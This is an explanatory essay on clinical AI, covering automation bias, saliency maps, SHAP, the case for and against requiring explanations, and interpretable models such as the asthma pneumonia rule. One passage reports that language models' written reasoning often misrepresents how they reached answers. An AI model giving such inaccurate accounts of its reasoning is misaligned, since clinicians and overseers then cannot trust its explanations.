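# Automation bias and misleading explanations in clinical AI

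## How clinical AI advises clinicians and what its explanations are

Clinical AI systems take in data about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and give the clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Many also display some kind of reason for the output. For example, when an emergency doctor reads the chest X-ray of a feverish 70-year-old man, the system might report "pneumonia, 85%" beside the image and overlay a heat map on the lower part of the right lung, red in the middle and fading to blue at the edges.

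If the method behind the heat map works properly, the red patch marks the part of the image that mattered most to the output, so the doctor knows where to look again. If the map had lit up over the shoulder, or over the lettering at the edge of the film, she would have had good reason to ignore the advice. But the map shows little beyond the location. A white area low in the lung can be pneumonia, fluid, a collapsed segment or a tumour, and the heat map could look the same for any of them. The colours also don't show whether the 85% score is accurate, meaning that about 85 of every 100 patients with that score have pneumonia. Only a count of outcomes over many patients could settle that. She still has to judge the white area herself, as she would have without the system, but now she has seen its answer first.

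### The systems in use

Image readers like this one mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram, for example, or outline a polyp on the screen during a colonoscopy. Radiology has the most entries on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices authorised for sale, which had passed 1,600 entries by September 2026, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Some image readers clearly help. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

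Risk-score software collects vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses as staff enter them in the health record, and computes the patient's chance of a condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It raises an alert when that chance passes a threshold. Sánchez notes that hundreds of US hospitals were using one such product, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently.

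Language-model assistants, such as those built on GPT-4, are newer programs trained on very large amounts of text. They answer a doctor's question in prose, summarise research or propose possible diagnoses. According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians use some kind of AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%; only 17% reported using AI to assist diagnosis. Physicians chose whether to take part, so keen users may be over-represented, and they reported their own use.

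The devices on the FDA's list therefore seem to be largely different from the tools that doctors most often say they use. In 2026, the FDA was still asking the public how it should evaluate devices built on generative AI, which includes language models.

All of these systems change the clinician's work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift from making the decision to reviewing an AI's output, often with little insight into how the AI reached it.

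### Forms of explanation

Developers offer explanations to make that review easier. The heat map on the X-ray is a saliency map, which marks the image regions said to have mattered most to the output. Risk scores usually come with feature attributions instead, which estimate how much each input moved the output for one patient. A sepsis alert might start from an average risk of 13% and then list lactate (plus 12 points), heart rate (plus 6), age (plus 3) and a normal blood pressure (minus 4), which brings this patient's risk to 30%. SHAP and LIME are two common methods for producing such lists.

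Other systems retrieve similar past cases. A program that classifies skin lesions could show the three stored photographs it rates as most similar to the patient's mole, each with its biopsy result. Language models add written reasoning. For example, a model might write that fever, cough and crackles at one lung base favour pneumonia over heart failure. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought when the model writes it before or with its answer. The model may also cite a source, for example by linking its advice on antibiotics to a national guideline.

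Some of these reasons take much more work to check than others. A doctor can open a guideline and see whether it contains the recommendation, although a match would not prove that the model derived its advice from there. She can inspect a flagged spot on a mammogram in seconds. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis argued in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. He offers this as a hypothesis for why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, and no trial in his review tested it.

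Most AI systems that read medical images use deep neural networks, which are black-box models, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output. A saliency map or feature attribution for such a model is a post hoc explanation, produced in a separate step after the output. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model that approximates the black box for cases close to the patient's, then uses the simple model to explain the output. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that the resulting explanation may not accurately represent how the original model works.

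An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for people to read its computation. Hildt's examples include logistic regression and decision trees. An even simpler model would be a score that gives one point each for age over 65, fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and advises admission at two points. A doctor who sees a score of two can name the two items. She can also object that the patient's confusion is long-standing dementia and should not count, which a heat map would not let her do.

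A chain of thought does not fit this division well. The model may write it before the answer, so the text can affect what follows, but it is not guaranteed to record the computation. Many authors also use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, and Hildt observes that neither concept has a good definition. The difference still matters for policy. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared by the FDA are black boxes, so requiring them to explain themselves currently means requiring post hoc explanations.

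It is easy to confuse an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computed, with its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to the reader. Suppose the X-ray model had relied on a label showing that staff took the image with a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients. A heat map highlighting the lower lung would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the label, which would look absurd but be far more useful to the doctor.

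A clinician at the bedside can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it reflects how the model reached its output. Hildt describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have approximated some of the networks poorly. A clinician looking at one of the maps could not tell which. Sánchez warns that if the map persuades her anyway, it may raise her trust without helping her tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

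### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians. It produces two kinds of error, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* includes in its definition. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, the system reports pneumonia when the white area on an X-ray is fluid from a failing heart, and the doctor prescribes antibiotics. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the same X-ray also shows a small nodule near the collarbone, but the system marks only the lower lung and the doctor misses the nodule.

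*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with computerised drug alerts, found errors of both omission and commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultation, predicts that language models will lead to both as well. One of its examples of a commission error is a doctor starting HIV drugs too early in a patient with a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

When the system wrongly reports pneumonia, the doctor can at least examine a heat map, but when it misses a case, it usually shows no explanation for her to check.

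A related problem is complacency, which AHRQ defines as poor monitoring of automated systems, especially highly reliable ones. A radiologist who has watched a program get 500 scans right may stop looking closely at the ones it passes as normal. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks on hand and when they are at the end of a shift.

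A clinician with automation bias gives the system's output too much weight against other evidence, while a complacent clinician has stopped monitoring the system. The distinction is not sharp, since authors often count giving up the search for further evidence as automation bias, and one cannot tell from a missed nodule which of the two caused it. The remedies still differ, because an explanation shown with the advice gives a biased clinician something to weigh but can do little for one who has stopped looking.

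### Measuring appropriate reliance

Clinicians can also err by ignoring good advice. Hildt describes a Danish trial in which software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. The software was more sensitive than the dispatchers, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, rather than simply relying on it less.

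Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Each participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then judges the case again.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer.
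- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

To calculate either rate, researchers need the correct answer and a record of the clinician's answer before seeing the AI's output. These are easier to get in a vignette study, where clinicians judge written or recorded cases instead of live patients, than on a ward where the output appears together with the scan.

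In an invented example of how the rates work, a clinician judges 100 X-rays as pneumonia or no pneumonia and keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 79 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Alone she would have been right in 70 cases. With the AI she is right in 79, because she gains 15 correct answers and loses 6. The AI alone would have been right in 80. A hospital that looked only at her accuracy would see a rise of 9 points and miss the six patients who would have been better off if she had never seen the AI's advice.

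The gain also depends on how good the model is. Suppose it performs worse at another hospital, so that the 20 and the 10 swap, but the clinician's two rates stay the same. She now gains 7.5 correct answers on average and loses 12, so accuracy falls by 4.5 points.

Neither rate covers the 10 cases in the fourth row, where the AI's wrong advice confirmed a mistake she had already made. These cases do count as over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Including them, she went along with 16 of the AI's 20 wrong outputs. Other measures exist. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies three main approaches in the literature and finds little research on their validity across fields. But this pair of rates has a clear advantage for judging explanations, because a single display can push the two in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation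 Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) caution against an explainability requirement, a rule that hospitals may use a model in care only if it can explain its individual outputs. They dispute supporters' hopes that explanations will earn the trust of staff and make the system's decisions transparent. They would rely instead on rigorous validation, including external validation, which tests a model on patients from places or periods that its developers did not use to build it.

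## The case against requiring explanations

Ghassemi and colleagues object to requiring explanations, so their argument can succeed even if some explanations help some doctors. They only need to show that current methods are unlikely to deliver what supporters hope for in decisions about individual patients, and that validation is a more direct way to reach the same goals, which include trust, transparency and less bias.

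### What explanations are supposed to achieve

Trust is an odd goal for a safety rule, because trusting a model more helps patients only when the model is right. Ghassemi raised this problem in a September 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She said people tend to over-trust AI when they believe it can do something they can't, or when they expect it to reduce a risk. Both conditions are common in emergency and intensive care. She also described research in which experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI. They were still as likely as novices to base their final decision on it, so a doctor can follow a system she says she distrusts.

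Explanations are also a poor way to find bias if the doctor sees them one at a time. Suppose a model underestimates the risk of heart attack in women. For any one woman, the explanation might list her age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and nothing would look wrong. The bias would show up only when someone compared the model's error rates for women and men. An explanation can also point to the wrong variable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper whose nearly 50 authors include Ghassemi, cites a criminal-justice model that seemed from its explanation to depend on race. It more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

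*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey of the field, concedes that explanations cannot guarantee that a model has the qualities people want, and that their benefits still need to be proven in practice.

### Explaining one patient's result

Babic, Gerke and colleagues focus on transparency in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). A post hoc explanation comes from a simpler model that is trained on the black box's outputs rather than on patient outcomes. This model must also differ from the black box somewhere, because a perfect copy would be just as hard to follow. Babic and colleagues say the doctor gains only "ersatz understanding", meaning she believes she understands the black box better when she doesn't.

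A correctly computed explanation can still mislead. Imagine a sepsis model that gives a risk of 50% to patients who have both a high lactate and a fast heart rate, and 10% to everyone else. Half of all patients have a high lactate, half have a fast heart rate, and the two are unrelated, so the average risk is 20%. For a patient with both signs, SHAP would split the extra 30 points equally, and the doctor would see plus 15 for lactate and plus 15 for heart rate. She might reasonably conclude that with a normal heart rate, the patient's risk would be 35%, but the model would give 10%. The SHAP values are correct, but they do not show how much the risk would fall if one sign were absent.

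Explanations can also be unstable. According to Babic and colleagues, changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. If the emergency doctor repeated the chest X-ray, the score might stay at 85% while the red patch moved from the lower lung to the edge of the heart. She would have no way to decide which map to believe.

Another problem is that a heat map marks only a location, so the doctor has to infer what the model responded to there. Afroogh and colleagues observe that people tend to assume the model relied on whatever they would have considered important, which is a form of confirmation bias. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will tend to read a red patch over the lower lung as infected tissue, even if the model responded to an imaging artefact that she cannot see.

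Showing which parts of an image influenced a model can reveal little about why it reached its conclusion. Researchers used an explanation method to highlight the parts of a dog photograph that supported classifying it as a husky, and then as a flute. The two explanations were almost identical. On a mammogram, a good heat map highlights the lump that the radiologist has already found, but she still has to decide whether to biopsy it.

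Babic and colleagues add that people like to turn loose facts into stories. They can easily turn "lactate, age, heart rate" into a story about an elderly patient going into shock. That story is more convincing than the list and may have nothing to do with the model's computation.

These are reasons to expect problems, but only experiments can show how often they occur. Some results support the concern. Certain saliency maps barely changed when researchers scrambled the model they were meant to explain, and in a trial with 457 clinicians, explanations did not help participants recognise that a model was biased.

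### Accountability and cost

Supporters of an explainability requirement often say it would help investigators find out what went wrong after a patient came to harm. Babic and colleagues accept this for interpretable models but not for post hoc explanations. A post hoc explanation that the model relied on lactate is an approximation, and it could lead an investigator away from the actual cause. Many products also combine several black boxes. For example, one program might outline the lungs, a second might score the outlined area, and a third might decide how soon a radiologist sees the scan. The investigator would need a partial explanation of each program, and would then have to work out how the explanations fit together.

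Requiring explanations would also keep developers from building some of the most complex models if regulators allowed only models that a simpler function can approximate well. Babic and colleagues think this would reduce accuracy little where the data consist of a few meaningful items from a patient's record, because simple models often do just as well there. They expect a larger loss of accuracy for images and genetic sequences. Patients would then face more missed diagnoses, and their doctors still could not depend on the explanations.

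### Inspecting a model across many patients

The same methods can be useful to developers. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi said people can and should use explanations to audit AI systems for flaws and biases.

Suppose a developer finds that 300 of 1,000 heat maps for chest X-rays highlight the label on portable films. Any one of these maps could be a fluke, but 300 suggest that the model is using the label. She can cover the label on every film and run the model again. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, she has good evidence of a fault. That evidence comes from the experiment, and she used the maps only to decide what to test. A doctor in the emergency department, with one map and a patient waiting, has no time for such experiments.

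Auditing also has limits. Looking at many maps helps with random errors, but if the method cannot detect a certain kind of artefact, all 1,000 maps will miss it. The results can also be hard to interpret. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that assigned imaging protocols in neuroradiology. Removing the words that an attribution method had highlighted made the model perform much worse, so those words mattered to its output. Yet experts who reviewed the highlighted words found that the method often missed the clinically decisive terms and stressed generic ones. The model may have been using the wrong words, the method may have misidentified the words it used, or the removal test may have covered only some of the words that mattered. The developer now has to debug both the model and the attribution method without knowing which is at fault, though she can keep testing without harming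 patients.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

If doctors can't rely on explanations, they need another reason to trust a model. They have long used drugs without fully understanding how they work, because of the drugs' effects on patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain after more than half a century of use. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism researchers still do not fully understand.

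Medicine has also had persuasive explanations for treatments that failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. The people who took them had more lung cancer and higher mortality than the control group. These cases support the position more strongly than the aspirin example because the explanations led to harm, which testing exposed. If rationales that experts had debated for years could mislead doctors so badly, a rationale that software produces in a second deserves even less weight.

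Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a credence good, a product that people use because they trust someone else's judgement of it. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe. They rely on the FDA's approval and on other experts who scrutinise and use the drug.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a philosophical basis for this kind of trust. They first argue that explanation methods only shift the problem of opacity from the model to the explanation method. If program P produces a heat map to show how black-box model A reached its diagnosis, the doctor has to believe that P describes A correctly, but P is just as opaque to her as A.

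Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For instance, she could trust a program's chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable, without following the calculation. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- checks of the program's output against known solutions and experimental data
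- analysis of whether its results are artefacts of the model
- its history of successful and failed use
- the judgement of experts

Reliabilism applies to P as well, which weakens the argument about P. If researchers built 100 models with a known flaw and a method's heat maps revealed the flaw in 95 of them, a doctor could trust the maps for the same reason she trusts the diagnosis, without understanding how either program works. The case against explanations therefore has to rest on their track record, not on opacity alone. Durán and Jongsma introduce reliabilism as a view that does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that one of their commentators' main worries was the use of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

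They think a doctor still has to decide how to act on a reliable result. For example, an algorithm may correctly warn that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to prevent an infection, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe they are putting safety first. A heat map would not settle their disagreement, which is about how to weigh the risks of treating too many babies against those of treating too few.

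### Is a model more like a drug or an X-ray machine?

One reply to the drug analogy is that a diagnostic model is more like an X-ray machine. A doctor may prescribe a pill without knowing its chemistry, but hospitals let only trained staff operate X-ray machines, and their training covers how the machines work. By the same standard, doctors should not use a model unless they understand it.

The reply has some force, but it matters what the training contains. A radiographer learns how X-rays form an image and what can spoil one, for example that a portable film can make the heart look enlarged and that movement causes blur. This general knowledge of the machine helps her recognise when she shouldn't trust an image, but she doesn't receive a separate account of how the machine produced each one. The equivalent for AI would be to teach doctors which patients the developers used, where the model's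 accuracy drops and which inputs cause errors. Ghassemi similarly said in her talk that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population in its training data. The comparison therefore supports training and good documentation, but gives little support to a rule that every output must come with a reason.

Durán and Jongsma argue that physicians cannot fully explain how an MRI scanner works, yet understand enough to be responsible for its use, including for mistakes the machine causes.

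However, engineers understand an X-ray machine well enough to predict many of its failures from its design, even if the radiographer does not. Nobody can do this for a deep neural network. Testing reveals most of its known failures, but a hospital may have scanners or patients unlike those in the tests. Drugs can also have side effects that trials missed, but a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs change with the equipment and the record system. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control over AI, and regard explainability as the main tool against it.

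The drug analogy also holds only if AI devices go through clinical trials as drugs do. As Babic and colleagues acknowledge, most AI devices at the time had reached the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusts such a clearance as she would a drug approval is relying on much less evidence. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* suggests that explanations may be needed for systems that, like these, have not yet been proven to work well in practice.

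Opponents of a requirement can answer that a doubtful explanation cannot replace a missing trial, and that the hospital should wait for one. This position is consistent, but dropping explanations is safe only if regulators require the testing meant to replace them, and in 2021 they mostly did not.

### What the position leaves open

None of these authors wants to stop research on explanation, and Babic and colleagues think that approximations of a black box can help researchers form hypotheses and improve a system. Ghassemi and colleagues make their recommendation "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so a method shown to be suitable could change their conclusion. Without a requirement, companies could still display explanations, though Babic and colleagues advise clinicians to be wary of them.

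Babic and colleagues would insist on interpretable models in some cases. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want everyone to be able to see the rules in advance, and would give up some accuracy for that. For detecting abnormal heart rhythms, they would choose the more accurate black box.

This exemption for interpretable models is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence Ghassemi cited in her talk. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people were less likely to catch obvious errors when the model displayed the formula behind its decision than when it gave no explanation. Interpretable models offer this kind of formula. If the result holds for clinicians, they can misuse even an explanation that is faithful to the model.

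The arguments also assume that a doctor makes the final decision. In 2025, Blackman reviewed both sides of the debate and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

Babic and colleagues suggest letting those doctors change the inputs and see what the model does. Doctors and parents already use decision aids this way when a baby may be born at the limits of viability. Testing inputs would also have prevented the misunderstanding about the sepsis score, because the results would have come from the model itself rather than an approximation of it. A doctor who entered a normal heart rate would have seen the risk fall to 10%, though she would still not know whether the model was right.

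### The 2026 restatement

The 2021 papers argued that current methods were not good enough to justify a rule. Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that post hoc explanation cannot be repaired. They consider a black box, M1, and the simpler model that explains it, M2. If M2 describes M1 completely and faithfully, people can understand M1 after all, and it never needed a post hoc explanation. If M2 does not, someone has to explain how M2 relates to M1. That takes a third model, M3, which raises the same problem, and so on without end.

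The dilemma works only if a partial explanation is useless until another model explains it. A street map leaves out most of the city but still helps people find the station. In reply to critics, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximations can improve users' functional understanding of a black box and make clinicians more accurate when they work with AI. The 2021 version of the argument is easier to defend because it depends only on the finding that current explanations do not work well enough.

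Afroogh and colleagues also extend the case to language models, whose written reasoning often misrepresents how they reached an answer. In one study they cite, a quarter of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect rationales for correct verdicts on the reliability of news. They expect more difficulty with agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps and choose their own tools. When several agents work together, the steps can differ from one run to the next, and an explanation written afterwards will leave much of this out. They recommend keeping tamper-resistant logs of what each agent did and enforcing rules automatically while the agents are running.

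They propose verification by experts instead of explanations. Specialists in each field would test models under standard protocols, certify their performance and continue to audit them. Everyone else would rely on the experts, much as patients take prescriptions without knowing pharmacology. Developers would still study how their models work internally. The paper does not cover interpretable models.

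The proposal leaves unclear what the experts would verify. If they certify a model before hospitals use it, the proposal is close to the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues recommended in 2021. But the paper also describes experts verifying individual outputs and recommendations. In a hospital, that expert would usually be the treating doctor, who would need something to check the output against.

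## The case for models that clinicians can inspect

A doctor who has to check an AI's advice needs to know something about how the model reached it. Authors who accept this disagree about how to provide that knowledge. Cinà and colleagues would keep black-box models where they are needed and improve their post hoc explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to abandon such explanations and build interpretable models instead.

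### Keeping post hoc explanations

Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explainable AI. They accept that explanations can be unfaithful, that readers misuse them and that nobody has an objective measure of a good one. They conclude only that these problems don't justify abandoning the search for better methods. On policy, they are more cautious than their title suggests. They think the methods may not be mature enough for hard requirements, and suggest that developers who use one should have to justify their choice, a proposal that Ghassemi and colleagues could probably accept.

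They reply to those who prefer validation that the choice is a "false dichotomy". A hospital can require thorough testing of every model and decide separately whether a particular tool also needs explanations. Software that speeds up scan reconstruction in the background might not need them, but a tool that predicts complications might, if doctors are supposed to weigh the reasons behind the risk.

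This is correct, but it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, which was that explanations of single outputs tell the doctor little and may mislead her. Testing the model as well does not remove that harm, so Cinà and colleagues also have to show that explanations do some good.

Cinà and colleagues compare the misuse of explanations to the misuse of p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, but Cinà and colleagues do not consider this a good reason to abandon significance tests. They would train users instead, and they note that European medical device rules already regulate such training.

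Reading a heat map is less like reading a p-value than it seems. A p-value has an exact definition, so a teacher can mark a student's reading of it right or wrong. A doctor's reading of a heat map can't be marked in the same way, because there is usually no agreed answer to what the map should have shown. Training also cannot teach doctors to tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one if the two look alike.

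Their argument about data types is better. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for studying a model across many patients but not for judging one output. Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection mostly concerns images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so the doctor has to guess what the model responded to in a highlighted area. But each input in a health record already means something to her. If the explanation highlights body mass index and glucose, she can ask whether those values are correct and whether they should matter for this patient.

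Suppose a sepsis alert lists a high lactate as its main reason, and the doctor knows that the blood sample stood for an hour before the laboratory analysed it. Lactate rises in a sample that stands too long, so she would repeat the test before starting treatment. Without the list, she would have to guess which of perhaps 40 inputs triggered the alert. Cinà and colleagues add that a doctor may see that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying. Reporting such cases can help the hospital discover a fault that affects many patients.

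However, a clinician can know what an input means without knowing how the model used it, as the correct but misleading SHAP values for lactate and heart rate showed. The argument supports using feature attributions to check the data more than it supports using them to follow the model's reasoning.

Cinà and colleagues also see a use for explanations before a trial begins. Trials are slow and expensive, and many drugs fail in them. If developers use explanations to find that a model behaves in a medically implausible way, they can discard it early. Explanations could also help identify which patient characteristics the trial should balance between its arms. Critics have little reason to object to this use, since developers do the inspecting. But some implausible patterns may be real. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical paper on interpretable models, Grote (2023) points out that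 medical knowledge is incomplete, so it can be hard to tell a spurious relationship from one that matters. Developers who discard every surprising model will therefore occasionally discard one that has picked up a real and unknown relationship.

### What patients need in order to contest a diagnosis

The explanations discussed so far were for doctors or developers. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) ask what explanations could do for patients. They borrow the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation has to fill the particular gap in knowledge that made someone ask. For example, a patient asks why staff used a contrast agent for her ultrasound scan, and the doctor describes how the agent reflects sound waves. The description may be true, but she wanted to know whether they suspected cancer.

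A woman who expects to hear that she has asthma may have questions if her doctor, with the help of an AI, diagnoses heart failure. If she asks how certain the diagnosis is, the doctor would have to tell her how accurate the AI is and why he followed it. If she asks why it is heart failure and not asthma, she is asking for what Ploug and Holm call a contrastive explanation. They say that AI systems often cannot supply one because they do not explain why they discarded the alternatives. She may also suspect that something went wrong, perhaps because she has heard that the company that sells the software also sells heart drugs. A list of the inputs that counted towards heart failure would not fully answer any of these questions, and would hardly address her suspicion.

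Ploug and Holm understate what current methods can do when they write that most explanations describe the system in general rather than the individual case. LIME and SHAP both explain single outputs. Counterfactual explanations, which state a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output, also partly provide a contrast. The woman might learn that the model would not have suggested heart failure if one blood test had been normal, but she still would not know whether the model was right.

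A patient who believes a diagnosis is wrong needs an effective way to contest it, as well as an explanation. Ploug and Holm doubt that explanations from current methods will help her much, because her grounds for objecting usually come from her own case and are unrelated to how the model works internally. They think a right to a second opinion may sometimes be necessary.

Their paper also contains a good counterexample, in which a patient learns that the model relies heavily on the result of a test she knows she never had. She could hardly have found this mistake without an explanation. They would presumably answer that such cases are rare, but they give no figures on how often patients contest AI-assisted diagnoses or on what grounds.

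Grote agrees that patients should not have to interpret explanations, since charts and statistical summaries would burden them too much. He proposes that the doctor tell them how the model works in general, or put that information in the consent form. The case for inspection therefore depends mainly on how clinicians and developers can use it.

### Replacing black boxes with interpretable models

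Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also objects that a post hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, she writes, it is wrong 10% of the time. Nobody knows which 10%, so a user can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That conclusion doesn't follow from the error rate alone, because doctors rely on plenty of tests that are wrong more often. They can do so because they know the error rate and can order another test when a result looks odd. The doctor at the bedside usually doesn't know an explanation's error rate and has no second test to check it with, which is a better reason to worry than the 10% itself.

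Rudin also makes the more practical argument that people who use a risk score often know things that are not in the data, and with a black box they cannot tell how far to adjust the score. Her examples include COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. A doctor has the same difficulty when a black box rates a patient's risk as low and she knows that he lives alone and cannot get to a pharmacy. If the model were a short list of points, she could see that it ignored his circumstances.

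Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1% of items, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3% if the form had three items. The difference matters less for hospital software that reads its inputs directly from the record, though the record can be wrong too.

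An interpretable model does not have to be a rule of thumb. Developers can have an algorithm search for the best short model by making it minimise

error rate + λ × size of the model,

where the size could be the number of rules and λ sets the price of each one. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of five rules is wrong for 20% of cases and a list of twelve is wrong for 17%. The short list scores 0.25 and the long one 0.29, so the algorithm prefers the short one.

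There are too many possible rule lists to try them all. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin describes, uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking each one. On records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list has three rules about age, sex and previous offences, and its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

### The asthma rule

Medicine has its own example of what people can learn by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large US project used machine learning to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a paper from 2015, describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic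 regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

The researchers also trained a program that produced readable rules, though it was less accurate. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, his account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma dangerous in pneumonia patients, so they usually admitted those with asthma immediately, often to intensive care. This treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana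 (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The rule was accurate about past patients, but applying it to new ones would have been dangerous because a hospital might have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept earlier patients' risk low.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma input and training again, but they worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive care, leading the networks to rate them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it was less accurate. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

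Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a newer kind of interpretable model, called a GA2M, which calculates a score by adding up separate terms:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(temperature) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that people can inspect to see how many points the model adds for each value of its input. A few terms cover pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

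The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the patient's score, it comes to at least −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of at least 30%. The doctor could do this sum herself. The model computes its prediction from these curves, so they explain the prediction faithfully.

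The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate curve looked odd because nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered all normal rates as zero.

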